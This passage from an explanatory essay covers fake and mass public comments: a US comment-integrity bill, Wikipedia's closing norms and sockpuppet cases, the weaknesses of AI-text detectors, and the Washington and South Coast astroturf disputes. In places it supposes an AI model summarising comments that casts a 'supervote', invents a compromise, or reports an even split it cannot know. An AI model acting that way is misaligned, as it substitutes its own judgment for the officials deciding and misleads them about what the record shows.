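Congress is considering making some of this advice a legal requirement. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced H.R. 9643, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), on 13 July 2026. The House passed an earlier version in May 2024, according to the Office of Rep. Clay Higgins. FastDemocracy's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024) lists that bill's last action as its placement on the Senate calendar in December 2024.

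On 22 July 2026 the House Oversight Committee voted 24 to 19 to report an amended version of the new bill to the full House. Legis1 records that Republicans cast all the votes in favour and Democrats all the votes against. In mid-August, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) still listed the committee's vote as the latest action, so neither chamber had passed the bill by then.

The committee's chairman, James Comer, offered a complete replacement text for that meeting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026). It would require each agency to:

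- verify "to the greatest extent possible", when a comment arrives electronically, whether a human being submitted it;
- decide, as far as practicable, whether it is a mass comment, and if so label the public copy in a form that both people and software can read;
- adopt a policy within a year on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments, and publish it.

The White House budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance. Comer's text drops a provision of the original bill that would have let agencies post one sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies. It keeps a clause under which nothing in the Act affects how an agency considers mass comments.

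The human check addresses only part of the problem in the FCC docket. It could have stopped the student's script, but a human worker typing in stolen names would pass it. Comer's text does not specifically address false attribution, which the industry's contractors used to produce millions of comments.

The bill also defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substance comes primarily from software. The Portuguese-speaking mother's comment should fall outside that definition, since the objection and the reason for it are hers, but an official looking at three fluent paragraphs might not realise this. The clause protecting mass comments doesn't cover computer-generated ones. An agency could adopt a policy of giving computer-generated comments little weight, though it would still have a duty to consider relevant comments. It would have to write that policy within a year, before getting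 much help with identifying such comments. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would have two years to recommend ways of recognising them.

### Could these rules silence real people?

Advocacy groups had already objected to drafts of the Conference's advice. In a May 2021 letter, more than 80 organisations and individuals, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that agencies might treat genuine mass comments as a burden and display them in ways that hid how many people had written. Free Press, a media advocacy group that signed the letter, argued that agencies must not treat these comments like fraudulent ones. It said doing so would most harm communities of colour, because other parts of policymaking already exclude them.

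The final recommendation partly answers this by telling agencies to include duplicates in their totals and denying that widespread participation is a problem. A supporter of the 2024 bill made a similar point in a House floor speech that Vote Smart reproduces, saying that agencies could post a representative sample but would still have to show how many copies had arrived. Comer's version goes further by removing the power to post only a sample, and its stated purpose describes mass comments as "a vital part of the regulatory process".

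This answers the worry about hidden numbers better than the worry about weight. A "mass comment" label shows that someone organised the submission, but a careless reader may think it means the senders are fake. The bill's own supporters have blurred this distinction. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins explains the bill by recalling batches of identical comments, many of which turned out to come from false profiles. An assistant should use these labels to group letters and look elsewhere for evidence about whether the senders exist.

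A strict human check on every submission could also make it harder to restore bulk uploads to Regulations.gov, the main federal website for comments. Organisations used to collect letters on their own sites and upload them through software, but the General Services Administration disabled that feature in August 2025. Public Citizen and more than 120 other groups asked for it back. People can still comment on the website or by post, but this takes more effort.

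Agencies could accept bulk uploads and still guard against fraud. James recommended safeguards against unauthorised automated submissions, and asked advocacy groups to confirm each person's consent before filing in that person's name. Consent records alone wouldn't be enough, since LCX fabricated nearly all of its records in at least three other campaigns. An agency could also write to a random sample of the people named in an upload and ask whether they had consented.

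## How Wikipedia closers discount suspect participants

Wikipedia's editors have dealt with sockpuppets in their debates since at least 2005, while agencies are still writing their first policies on fake comments. A Wikipedia closer may give no weight to fake participants and to some real ones. This works largely because editors have already agreed on policies that a closer can test arguments against, and because the site publicly records each account's edits.

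The pages that describe these norms differ in authority. Policies and guidelines have strong support among editors. Information pages explain how things usually work, and essays give the opinions of one or more editors, which others may not share. Much of the guidance on closing is in essays, although editors follow a few of them as closely as guidelines.

### A formal close, step by step

Suppose twenty editors debate whether to delete an article about a small board-game publisher. Sixteen want to delete it because nearly all its sources are the publisher's own press releases. Four want to keep it because a regional newspaper once ran a profile of the company.

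The closer should be an experienced editor with no stake in the result. Under Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, an editor who wants to close one particular debate probably shouldn't. The closer reads the whole debate, the policies that participants cite and any earlier discussions they link to. Closers who are unsure how to read a debate can ask others on *Discussions for discussion*, Wikipedia's forum for discussion closers, before announcing a result.

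The closer then sets aside comments that don't address the question, misread a policy or have no basis in one. This includes "I love their games", whether one fan wrote it or fifty did. The closer uses policy to weigh the arguments that remain. An argument about the core of a policy counts for more than one about a minor detail, and a good rebuttal can weaken either. In the board-game debate, the demand for independent sources is a strong argument, but whether one newspaper profile satisfies it is a matter of judgement.

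Vote counts are most useful for questions like that, because they show which reading of a policy most editors share. Sixteen to four is decent evidence that editors don't think one profile is enough. As a very rough guide, closers tend to find no consensus when support is between 30% and 70%, and the quality of the arguments matters more near those limits. Closers give less weight to comments that only agree with an earlier editor than to more substantial ones. They may also give less weight to an editor who admits to a mild preference, but they don't give extra weight to "strong support", because everyone would write it if they did.

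Finally, the closer states the outcome and explains it. A good explanation acknowledges the losing arguments and gives reasons for any discounting, especially if counting the participants on each side would have suggested a different result.

A closing statement can be short, as a recent example shows. On 4 August 2026, an editor called Mz7 closed a discussion about what new accounts must do to gain certain editing rights. According to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, 74 people had made 163 comments. Mz7 found consensus to keep the requirements but start the counters from an account's first edit instead of its creation, and noted a general lack of evidence for changing the status quo. The new starting point should make it slightly harder to register a batch of accounts and let them age before using them.

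### Supervotes and appeals

A supervote is a close that expresses the closer's own view instead of what the discussion supports. According to Wikipedia's essay on supervotes, if the minority's arguments rest on policy and the majority's don't, a closer may follow the minority, and would be supervoting by following the majority just because it was larger. But the closer shouldn't overrule a lopsided debate unless the majority's position has serious policy problems. An editor who thinks everyone has missed something should join the debate and let someone else close it.

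It seems especially easy for an assistant to cast a supervote by forcing a compromise that the participants didn't want or by choosing a solution that nobody discussed. For example, a model trying to find a fair outcome for the street might write that residents would accept closing it at weekends, which is the model's own opinion if no resident proposed it.

Participants can challenge a close, first by asking the closer to explain or change it. A closer may reverse a decision after learning that sockpuppets manipulated the debate. If asking the closer fails, participants can ask other editors to review whether the close was reasonable, not whether it was the best one possible. For extremely contentious debates, the advice recommends a panel, typically of three administrators, who are editors with extra powers such as blocking accounts. If someone repeatedly ignores consensus, editors can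 ban them from closing deletion debates.

### Who gets less weight

A closer normally ignores who the participants are. The advice makes an exception for sockpuppets, canvassed editors and single-purpose accounts, which "will normally get little to no weight".

Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy allows an editor to have a second account for some purposes, such as privacy, but not to look like another person in the same debate. The policy also covers cases where editors can't tell whether they face one user with sockpuppets or several users with similar habits. In 2005 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel that settles serious disputes, decided that editors may treat such accounts as one user.

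If the town applied this rule to the 600 suspect letters and they turned out to come from the residents' association, it would leave 599 people uncounted. Such errors do less harm on Wikipedia because the merged accounts' arguments are still considered, and arguments are supposed to settle the debate. The council also wants to know how many people object, so the error could change its decision.

**Recruited outsiders.** Wikipedians call people "meatpuppets" if someone recruits them from outside Wikipedia to support one side. The sockpuppetry policy advises using the word with care because some people find it insulting. In votes and similar discussions, editors may disregard new users or give them much less weight, especially if many of them express the same opinion. Wikipedia's guide to deletion gives the example of a web forum whose members turn up to save the article about it. It also says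 recruits are hard to distinguish from newcomers who want to improve the encyclopedia.

**Canvassing** means selectively inviting people who are likely to take a particular side. It can skew the count even when the people who respond are real, established editors with views of their own. If someone invites ten allies to a debate of twenty people, the count no longer reflects what editors in general think.

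A **single-purpose account** edits only one narrow subject or seems to edit for a single cause. In a debate, any editor can tag such an account with a note that it has made few or no edits outside the topic. Wikipedia's essay on single-purpose accounts discourages careless tagging. The label doesn't fit someone who writes only about spiders, because that subject is broad enough, or a long-standing editor who has recently turned to one subject. A handful of edits isn't enough evidence for the label either.

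According to the essay, a tagged user's comments should still get full weight if they make good points that fit Wikipedia's policies. This conflicts with the advice that single-purpose accounts normally get little or no weight, though "normally" allows exceptions. One sensible way to reconcile the two is to discount the newcomer in the head count but judge their argument like anyone else's. An assistant could do the same with the letter about the ambulance route.

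### Machine-written comments

Editors may strike out or collapse comments that a language model obviously generated, according to Wikipedia's information page on large language models. The reasoning is that Wikipedia makes decisions through discussion, and comments that don't represent a real person's thoughts don't contribute to it. Editors who keep posting such comments risk a block.

The rule has an exception for people who use a model to express their own ideas better. A non-native English speaker may use one to check grammar or translate unfamiliar words. The Portuguese-speaking mother's letter about the street would be a borderline case, because the chatbot did more than translate her words. The page recommends that editors in her position use a machine translation tool instead of a chatbot.

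The word "obviously" limits the rule to clear cases, which matters because guesses about who wrote a text can be wrong. Collapsing a comment is still harsher than the treatment of single-purpose accounts, because it hides the comment's argument too. Little is usually lost on Wikipedia, since another editor who sees a good point in the collapsed text can repeat it.

These rules have different standing, and editors can rewrite any of them:

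| Page | Standing | Date of wording | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia's sockpuppetry page | Policy | April 2024 | Editors may treat indistinguishable accounts as one user |
| Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions | Essay | June 2024 | Sockpuppets, canvassed editors and single-purpose accounts normally get little or no weight |
| Wikipedia's essay on single-purpose accounts | Essay | April 2024 | Good points get full weight despite a tag |
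| Wikipedia's essay on supervotes | Essay | June 2024 | Closers must not substitute their own view |
| Wikipedia's information page on large language models | Information page | June 2026 | Editors may strike or collapse obviously generated comments |

The sentence about little or no weight was still in place in early 2026, when Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder turned critic, quoted it in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus* (Sanger, 2026).

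### The Runcorn case

Sockpuppets do the most damage when policy can't settle the question. For example, when an editor asks to become an administrator, other editors say whether they trust the candidate, and senior editors called bureaucrats decide largely by the percentage in favour.

In June 2007 investigators concluded that one person controlled an administrator account called Runcorn and at least nine others. The Signpost's *Sockpuppeting administrator desysopped, banned* reports that many of these accounts had voted together. A request for adminship by an editor called Jreferee had ended with 69% support, outside the range in which bureaucrats usually exercise discretion. Without six opposing votes from Runcorn and the sockpuppets, it would have ended with 75%, and Jreferee might have become an administrator.

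The two percentages give a rough total. If there were N votes, 0.69N were in favour. That number also equals 0.75(N − 6), because removing the six opposing votes doesn't change the number in favour. Setting these equal gives N = 75, with about 52 votes in favour and 23 against. Because the percentages are rounded, the total could be anywhere from about 65 to 89. Six accounts, or about 8% of the votes, were enough to lower support from 75% to 69%. Counting one of the six as the legitimate vote of the person behind them would have put support at 52 out of 70, or 74%.

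A bureaucrat who read only the request would have seen six opponents, one of them an administrator. Investigators needed much more evidence to connect the accounts. Editors had suspected several of them since December 2005, but some had returned to editing. The breakthrough came when an investigator linked one account to an internet address that someone had used for double voting. The investigators used CheckUser, a restricted tool that shows which addresses an account has edited from, and compared the accounts' habits. At least three had written articles about British scientists that read like résumés and came from *Who's Who*.

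CheckUser can reveal a link between two accounts but can't prove that there isn't one. An assistant that receives only the text of a debate can't run CheckUser and doesn't have the eighteen months of suspicion to draw on.

### When manipulation hides the result

Suppose fourteen new accounts join the board-game debate and ask to keep the article. If they write only that the publisher makes wonderful games, the closer can set their comments aside without finding out who they are. But if each argues, in different words, that one newspaper profile is enough, they are addressing the kind of question on which the number of people on each side matters.

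If the fourteen are independent newcomers whom the closer decides to count, 16 of 34 people (47%) want to delete the article, which is well inside the usual range for no consensus. If one of the original four is running all fourteen accounts, 16 of 20 people (80%) want to delete it, which points to a clear consensus to delete.

The advice distinguishes "no consensus", which means that the closer has examined opinion and found it balanced, from "consensus cannot be evaluated", which means that sockpuppetry, canvassing or similar problems are so extensive that the closer can't determine the true result. According to the advice, the second is very rarely the only outcome, and closers shouldn't use it for a debate they don't understand, which they should leave to someone else.

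The article probably survives either way, because Wikipedia usually keeps things as they are when editors don't agree on a change. But after a finding of no consensus, the next editor who wants to delete the article will read in the record that opinion was split, when it may have been four to one in favour of deletion.

An assistant summarizing the street comments faces the same choice. If it drops the suspect bloc and reports that commenters are evenly divided, it states as a finding something it doesn't know. To be accurate, it should say that nobody can determine the balance from the file alone.

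Anyone who prefers the status quo can exploit this answer by flooding a debate until nobody can evaluate it, which leaves the status quo in place. A closer can limit the damage by deciding whatever doesn't depend on the suspect accounts. In the board-game debate, for example, the closer might still find that everyone agreed press releases don't count as independent sources. The next debate would then only need to cover the newspaper profile.

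### Sanger's criticism

Sanger objects to having a closer declare a winner at all. In Wikipedia's early days, Sanger argues, editors with opposing views sought consensus on a text that described all their positions fairly. Now a closer judges the quality of the arguments, and one side's position becomes "the consensus" even if many people still disagree. Sanger also complains that the advice on closing never mentions compromise. The June 2024 text of that advice did mention it once, in an instruction not to impose a compromise that no participant had suggested.

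In *End decision-making by "consensus"*, Sanger suggests that disputes could instead go to a committee whose members have each proved they are one unique person. Randomly chosen members would vote. Another option is to weight the votes as the social network X does for Community Notes, the notes its users add to misleading posts.

In Edit History's *Larry Sanger's Nine Theses on Wikipedia, Ranked*, the Wikipedia editor D. F. Lovett worries that voting would let sockpuppets and recruited outsiders overrun every discussion. Lovett was answering a short version of the voting proposal. Identity checks would stop most sockpuppets, and random selection would make recruiting less effective. But somebody would have to hold the identity records, which could put editors at risk. Lovett notes in the same piece that governments have imprisoned people for editing Wikipedia.

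Policy restrains both closers and the people who recruit participants. If fifty fans want to keep a badly sourced article, they have to persuade editors to change the sourcing rule for every article, which is much harder than winning one debate. A closer who sides with four editors against the fifty is applying a rule that a wider group accepted earlier.

Sanger's ban shows both the case for these norms and the discomfort they cause. While editors were debating Sanger's proposal for a group to promote intellectual diversity on Wikipedia, Sanger posted a link to the debate to 91,000 followers on X. The post was worded fairly neutrally, noting that there were lots of people on each side, but Sanger's followers were not a neutral audience. Editors banned Sanger for canvassing on 22 June 2026, as Bri, Smallbones and colleagues (2026) report in *An exclusive club*. Sanger denies the charge, Bandler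 (2026) reports in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting 'anti-bias initiative'*.

404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'* reports that the editor who closed the discussion about banning Sanger found "clear consensus". Sanger called it a kangaroo court with no formal charges and no separation between prosecutor and judge. Editors also had to lift the ban and impose it again because it was first imposed before the required 72 hours of discussion were over. In Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), Britta Gustafson, an editor for 25 years, defends the rule against canvassing, arguing that outside invitations select who takes part and stop other editors from overseeing the process.

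That defends the rule on canvassing well, but doesn't fully answer the complaint about closers. Policies need interpretation, and a few people may do most of it. *Who Decides What Stays and Why?* (2026), a study of deletion debates on Chinese Wikipedia, found that a small and shrinking group holds the authority to close them. Any bias in that group will affect many debates, though this finding doesn't show that the group is biased. An assistant that closed thousands of debates would concentrate that power further. Sanger also has a point about the word "consensus", which most outsiders take to mean that nearly everyone agreed.

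### What doesn't carry over to dockets

A Wikipedia closer can call an argument weak because it contradicts a content policy that editors have agreed on. A town council or agency has no equivalent policies. A statute may rule out some options and require the agency to consider certain factors, but no settled policy determines how much a quiet street is worth compared with a longer drive. An assistant that called the drivers' complaint weak would therefore be deciding the question for the council.

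Dockets also lack an edit history. Under Wikipedia's guide to deletion, closing administrators consider each participant's contribution history, but most people who write to the town will have written only once, about one street. The council most wants to hear from these people because they live there, even though nearly all of them would be single-purpose accounts by Wikipedia's standards.

Canvassing isn't against the rules in a public consultation, either. The residents' association can e-mail its members and nobody else, and the council may even welcome it. An assistant that applied Wikipedia's rule and gave the members' letters little or no weight would be discounting the kind of organised campaign that American agencies accept as legitimate.

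Wikipedia's participants have ways to correct a closer that most commenters elsewhere lack. During the debate they can reply to one another, point out suspected sockpuppets and restate good arguments found in bad comments. Afterwards they can read the close and appeal. If the assistant mistakes a resident's letter for part of a fake campaign, the resident may never see the summary and has no noticeboard on which to ask for a review.

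## What counts as evidence that comments are fake

An observation is evidence that comments are fake only if it is more likely if they are fake than if they are real. The similarity and timing of the 600 suspect letters about the street make it very unlikely that 600 people wrote independently, but they barely help to show whether the letters came from the shopkeeper's script or the residents' association's template.

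Similar wording and close timing are weak evidence that comments are fake, even together. One e-mail from a group to its members would cause both, so an assistant that treats them as separate grounds for suspicion counts the same evidence twice.

The table runs roughly from weak evidence to strong. Whoever runs the website usually holds the stronger kinds.

| Evidence | What it can show | Innocent cause | Can an assistant with only the text see it? |
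| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing style | Software probably wrote the words | A resident used a chatbot, or writes stiff English | Yes |
| Near-duplicate text | The comments have a common source | An association's template | Yes |
| Bursts in time | Something set off many submissions at once | A newsletter, a news story or a deadline | Only if the file includes times |
| Account history | An account is new, or behaves like another one | A newcomer, or two friends with the same interests | Rarely |
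| Network and device records | Two submissions came from the same connection or machine | A shared home, library or advocacy platform | No |
| Replies from the named authors | A particular person did or didn't send a comment | The person forgot, or didn't recognise the description | No |

### Writing style

In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho Medicaid proposal and submitted them to a federal website. People who tried to tell such comments from human ones did about as well as guessing. That result is outdated because the models, the readers and the detection software have all changed.

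Readers now seem to do somewhat better than guessing at spotting AI-written text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had five admissions officers at an American master's programme judge up to 100 essays each. About half the essays were probably AI-written, according to the commercial detector GPTZero. The officers' AUC was 0.70, which means they would rate a random AI-written essay as more suspicious than a random human one about 70% of the time. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality.

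The best commercial detectors do much better than that. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a test of one of them, Pangram 4, on 20,100 web pages from a control period in which nearly any flag would be an error. Pangram flagged two pages, while an open detector flagged 1,593. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 AI-written ones, though with a sample of only 200 human texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1.5%.

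People who write in a second language have had good reason to distrust AI-text detectors. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study of seven detectors, one of which flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as AI-written. Whether this still happens depends on the detector. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero flagged almost no essays submitted before ChatGPT's release, and they saw no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others.

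Free AI-text detectors differ widely in how often they wrongly flag human writing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors, none of them a leading commercial product, on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.0% of the manuscripts, MAGE 16.7%, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2%, a RoBERTa-based detector 93.1%, and log-rank all of them. After human editors polished the English without changing the content, Fast-DetectGPT's false alarm rate rose to 31.6% and MAGE's fell to 7.6%. A report that an AI detector flagged a comment is therefore very weak evidence unless the reader knows which detector was used.

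Public comments are also harder to check for AI writing than essays or manuscripts, because many are only a sentence or two long. Most detectors come with a recommended minimum length, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The detection company Turnitin reported that its false alarms differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, which would include many letters to a town council. The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI. It also points out that a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, whereas a detector gives only a verdict and a score. This leaves a wrongly flagged commenter with nothing specific to rebut.

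Detectors also miss machine-written text. Pangram 4 caught about 71% of the non-English machine text in one benchmark. None of these figures apply to a general-purpose assistant that decides a letter sounds like a chatbot. Someone would have to test that assistant separately.

### What a flag means when few comments are machine-written

Suppose 200 of 10,000 comments are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of human comments. It flags 180 machine-written comments and 98 of the 9,800 human ones. More than a third of the 278 flagged comments are human, despite the 1% false positive rate.

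The reason is that a flag is 90 times as likely on a machine-written comment as on a human one, but there were 49 human comments for every machine-written one to begin with. The odds that a flagged comment is machine-written are therefore only 90 to 49. If the detector still catches 90%, the false-alarm rates from the tests above give very different results:

| False-alarm rate | Machine-written comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Human share of flags |
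| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% (Pangram 4 on old web pages) | 180 | 1 | under 1% |
| 1% (the example) | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 25.2% (Fast-DetectGPT on non-native manuscripts) | 180 | about 2,470 | 93% |

Human readers would do even worse. In a sample where about half the essays were AI-written, when the admissions officers thought an essay was probably AI-written, GPTZero also classified it as AI-written 68% of the time. With the same skill and only 2% machine-written comments, about 96% of the people they suspected would have written their own comments.

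In some dockets, about 2% of comments may be AI-generated. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports a Pangram check of all 144 comments in two Federal Communications Commission proceedings, one on moving telephone networks to internet technology and one on space licensing. Pangram classed 131 comments as fully human and two as fully AI-generated, and found traces of AI in the other 11. Both proceedings were technical and mostly drew companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, so the result is weak evidence about dockets that attract mass campaigns.

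One of the 11 was a filing by the satellite company Embratel. Its opening sections, on topics such as foreign ownership, looked human, but Pangram scored several later, more routine sections above 50% for AI. The Institute thinks the company's lawyers probably used AI to help draft those parts. Claude wrote the Institute's own post from a researcher's prompts. A detector could correctly flag that post as AI-written, but the post would still express the Institute's view.

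Discounting machine-written comments would also affect some groups more than others. In the 2025 admissions cycle, 69% of international applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero flagged, compared with 39% of domestic applicants. If commenters behave similarly, a rule against machine-written text would mostly affect people writing in a second language, even if the detector made no mistakes. This could soon matter in California, where a state senator has introduced SB 1159, a bill that would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

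### Repeated text and sudden bursts

Near-duplicate text is good evidence that comments have a common source, but it is becoming less useful for finding fakes. Someone faking comments can easily use a language model to word each one differently, while an honest association may still send its members one template. An assistant that relies on duplication will then flag the members' comments as fake and miss the generated ones.

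A case from Washington State shows that duplicates and timing are hard to interpret even with more information than the comments' text. In February 2026, the state legislature was considering a 9.9% tax on personal income above $1 million. Anyone can register as "pro" or "con" on a web form before a committee hearing without writing a comment, so there may be no writing style to examine. By the afternoon before the House hearing, the form had collected over 100,000 names against the tax and fewer than 10,000 marked "pro" or "other", according to KUOW's *Supporters claim fraudulent sign-ins made Washington's proposed 'millionaire's tax' look unpopular* (2026).

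Supporters of the tax said many of the opponents were fake. The Spokesman-Review's *State senator, former congressman among those who allege fraudulent opposition* (2026) reports that Invest in Washington Now, an advocacy group that supports the tax, counted at least 15,573 duplicates for an earlier Senate hearing and more than 22,251 for the House hearing. In a statement, April Berg, who chaired the House committee, cited potentially tens of thousands of instances of "fraudulent or duplicate data" (Washington State House Democrats, *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax*, 2026).

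A duplicate sign-in isn't necessarily fraudulent, because two people can both be called John Smith, and one person can press the button twice or sign in again after a reminder. Berg's staff had looked for duplicates with what Berg called "a quick control f", according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*. A text search can't tell these cases apart. John Braun, the Senate's Republican leader, had said after the Senate hearing that its duplicates were relatively few and appeared on both sides.

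Removing the duplicates also wouldn't have changed which side was ahead. If all 22,251 House duplicates were surplus entries against the tax, roughly 78,000 opposing entries would remain, compared with fewer than 10,000 others. Republicans answered that 100,000 unique people had signed in. One of them, Chris Corey, based a similar figure on unique e-mail addresses, according to Citizen Portal's machine-written meeting summary, *GOP leaders decry proposed income tax, point to disputed sign-in irregularities*. But one person can create many addresses, as the student in the 2017 internet docket did.

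GeekWire reports that the group also cited duplicate names arriving within seconds of each other as a sign of automation, although the form had a CAPTCHA to block bots. Short gaps alone don't prove automation in a list this long, because if 100,000 people sign in over five days, one arrives about every four seconds on average. A rush also had an obvious innocent cause, a newsletter that Senate Republicans sent on 19 February titled *SIGN IN TO OPPOSE THE INCOME TAX...AGAIN!* (2026).

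The group had better evidence in the entries that people had disowned. It said it had confirmed more than 100 false sign-ins, and Invest in Washington Now reported that many of these came within seconds of one another. A hundred entries spread randomly over five days would be more than an hour apart on average, so the clustering suggests that someone was working through a list of names. One false entry was in the name of Victoria Hunt, a state senator who had co-sponsored the bill. Another registered a union official, Adam Glickman, as an opponent at 4:32 a.m. A newsletter can explain why thousands of people signed in that week, but it doesn't explain false entries like these.

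Even so, nobody can estimate the total number of false entries from these 100, because the people most likely to complain were supporters of the tax who found themselves listed as opponents. An opponent whose name someone else had entered might never have noticed or cared. The reports also don't show who was responsible, and an assistant shouldn't assume it was the side the entries favoured.

It isn't clear that AI produced the fake sign-ins. *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments* (Wilson, 2026) calls the campaign apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system, but an ordinary script can enter a name and choose "con". The House clerk's office was investigating in late February. Whatever it found, KUOW's caution would still apply to the real sign-ins, which mostly show how well interest groups can organise their supporters.

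### Account histories and network records

Unlike most dockets, forums keep a record of what each account has done before. In 2017, Srijan Kumar and colleagues studied sockpuppets in nine online comment communities. They identified the sockpuppets largely by finding accounts that repeatedly posted from the same internet address in the same discussions within minutes of each other. They then tested whether software could recognise the sockpuppets from their behaviour and writing. Its AUC was 0.91 for detecting whether one person ran a given pair of accounts, but only 0.68 for detecting whether a single account was a sockpuppet.

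So checking whether two accounts belong to the same person is more promising for an assistant than checking whether one account is fake. But the number of pairs grows quickly. A debate with 20 participants has 190 pairs, and a method that wrongly links 1% of them would produce about two false matches. The 1,200 street comments make 719,400 pairs, so the same error rate would produce around 7,000. The study also started from shared addresses, so it could easily have missed anyone who used a different connection for each account.

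Network and device records are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how anyone writes. They helped Wikipedia's investigators expose the Runcorn accounts. But they identify a connection or a machine rather than a person. Everyone in a household or public library may share an internet address, and a forger can use a different address for each fake account.

### The South Coast e-mails

The remaining option is to ask the people named on the comments. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers the Los Angeles area, tried this with a campaign that many reports now describe as fake.

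In June 2025 the district's board considered two rules that would have set rising sales targets for electric furnaces and water heaters and charged manufacturers fees on gas ones. More than 20,000 e-mails opposed the rules, although most items on the board's agenda get fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

Hayley Smith of the Los Angeles Times later used public records to report that the e-mails had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform" (the story is also available as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but didn't answer questions about who had paid for it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the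 rules. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region.

The headline went further than the evidence, as the story itself acknowledged that it wasn't clear how the campaign had used AI. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that Clevinger has since denied using AI tools in this campaign, but confirmed that CiviClick offers them to clients for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, is highly sceptical of the denial. CiviClick has an obvious interest in denying AI use, but neither the district nor the reporters have shown that AI wrote the e-mails.

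Other writers have left out the uncertainty. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026) states that the e-mails "were not all real" and that an AI-powered platform generated at least 20,000 of them. Skerry's memo for Public Citizen calls them AI-generated. An assistant that searched the web would find the claim repeated many times, mostly by people relying on the same newspaper story.

Clevinger's denial also doesn't settle the more important question of whether the people named had agreed to send anything. The district had some reason to doubt that they had, because its staff noticed suspicious language patterns and metadata. One e-mail thanked the district's own executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule the district had written, and several messages under different people's names came from a single CiviClick address. A script inventing senders could produce all of this,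 but so could a badly designed template on a platform that sends e-mail on behalf of real users.

The district therefore contacted 172 of the people named and asked whether they had sent a comment or authorised someone else to. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them.

Three of the five people who replied denied writing their e-mails, but five replies are too few to show that most of the 20,000 e-mails were fake. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would deny writing theirs runs from about 15% to 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 e-mails. If the true share were 15%, three or more denials among five people would happen about one time in 40, and if it were 95%, three or fewer would be about as rare.

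That calculation leaves out the 167 people who didn't reply, which is a larger problem. People who discover that someone has used their name may be angry enough to answer, which would raise the share of denials. But an invented person can't answer, and someone who has never heard of the district might delete its message as spam, which would lower it. The false share of the 172 comments could be anywhere from 2%, if all 167 people had sent theirs, to 99%, if none had.

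The district rightly said it couldn't draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch. The replies do suggest that the campaign included some real supporters and at least three people who hadn't knowingly taken part, unless those three had forgotten. Reports from elsewhere make false attribution more plausible. Takemura describes two North Carolina county commissioners who replied to e-mails from a CiviClick campaign for a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named hadn't sent them. That is a reason to investigate the California e-mails, but it doesn't show how many were false.

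No one knows whether the e-mails changed the vote, either. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the e-mails almost certainly influenced it. Klink, a consultant with reason to advertise success, boasted that the platform "made the ultimate difference". But the board was under other pressure too. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board to expect a legal challenge. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers joined the calls for an investigation in March 2026. No formal investigation had begun by mid-March.

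A survey with 100 replies from a random sample, 60 of them denials, would have narrowed the district's interval to between 50% and 70%. Getting those replies matters more than sending more e-mails, so the district could have telephoned or written to people who didn't answer, and recorded how many addresses didn't work. Nastri told the board in March that the agency was considering a "more aggressive" check.

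The town clerk could do the same on a smaller scale. An assistant can pick 30 of the 600 suspect letters at random and draft the question, but the clerk has to make the calls. If all 30 people confirm that they wrote their letters, fakes probably make up less than 10% of the bloc.

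## Counting voices that are not independent

Suppose all 30 people the clerk calls confirm their letters. Nearly all of the 600 letters then come from real residents, but they signed the same template. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that people formed their opinions separately, so if the template claims that the diversion would double the traffic past the primary school, 600 signatures give the council little more reason to believe this than the template alone does.

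### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is likely to be right. His result applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, such as whether traffic past the school would double. If every voter has the same probability p of being right, p is more than one half, and the voters judge independently of one another, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching certainty. If p is 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98%.

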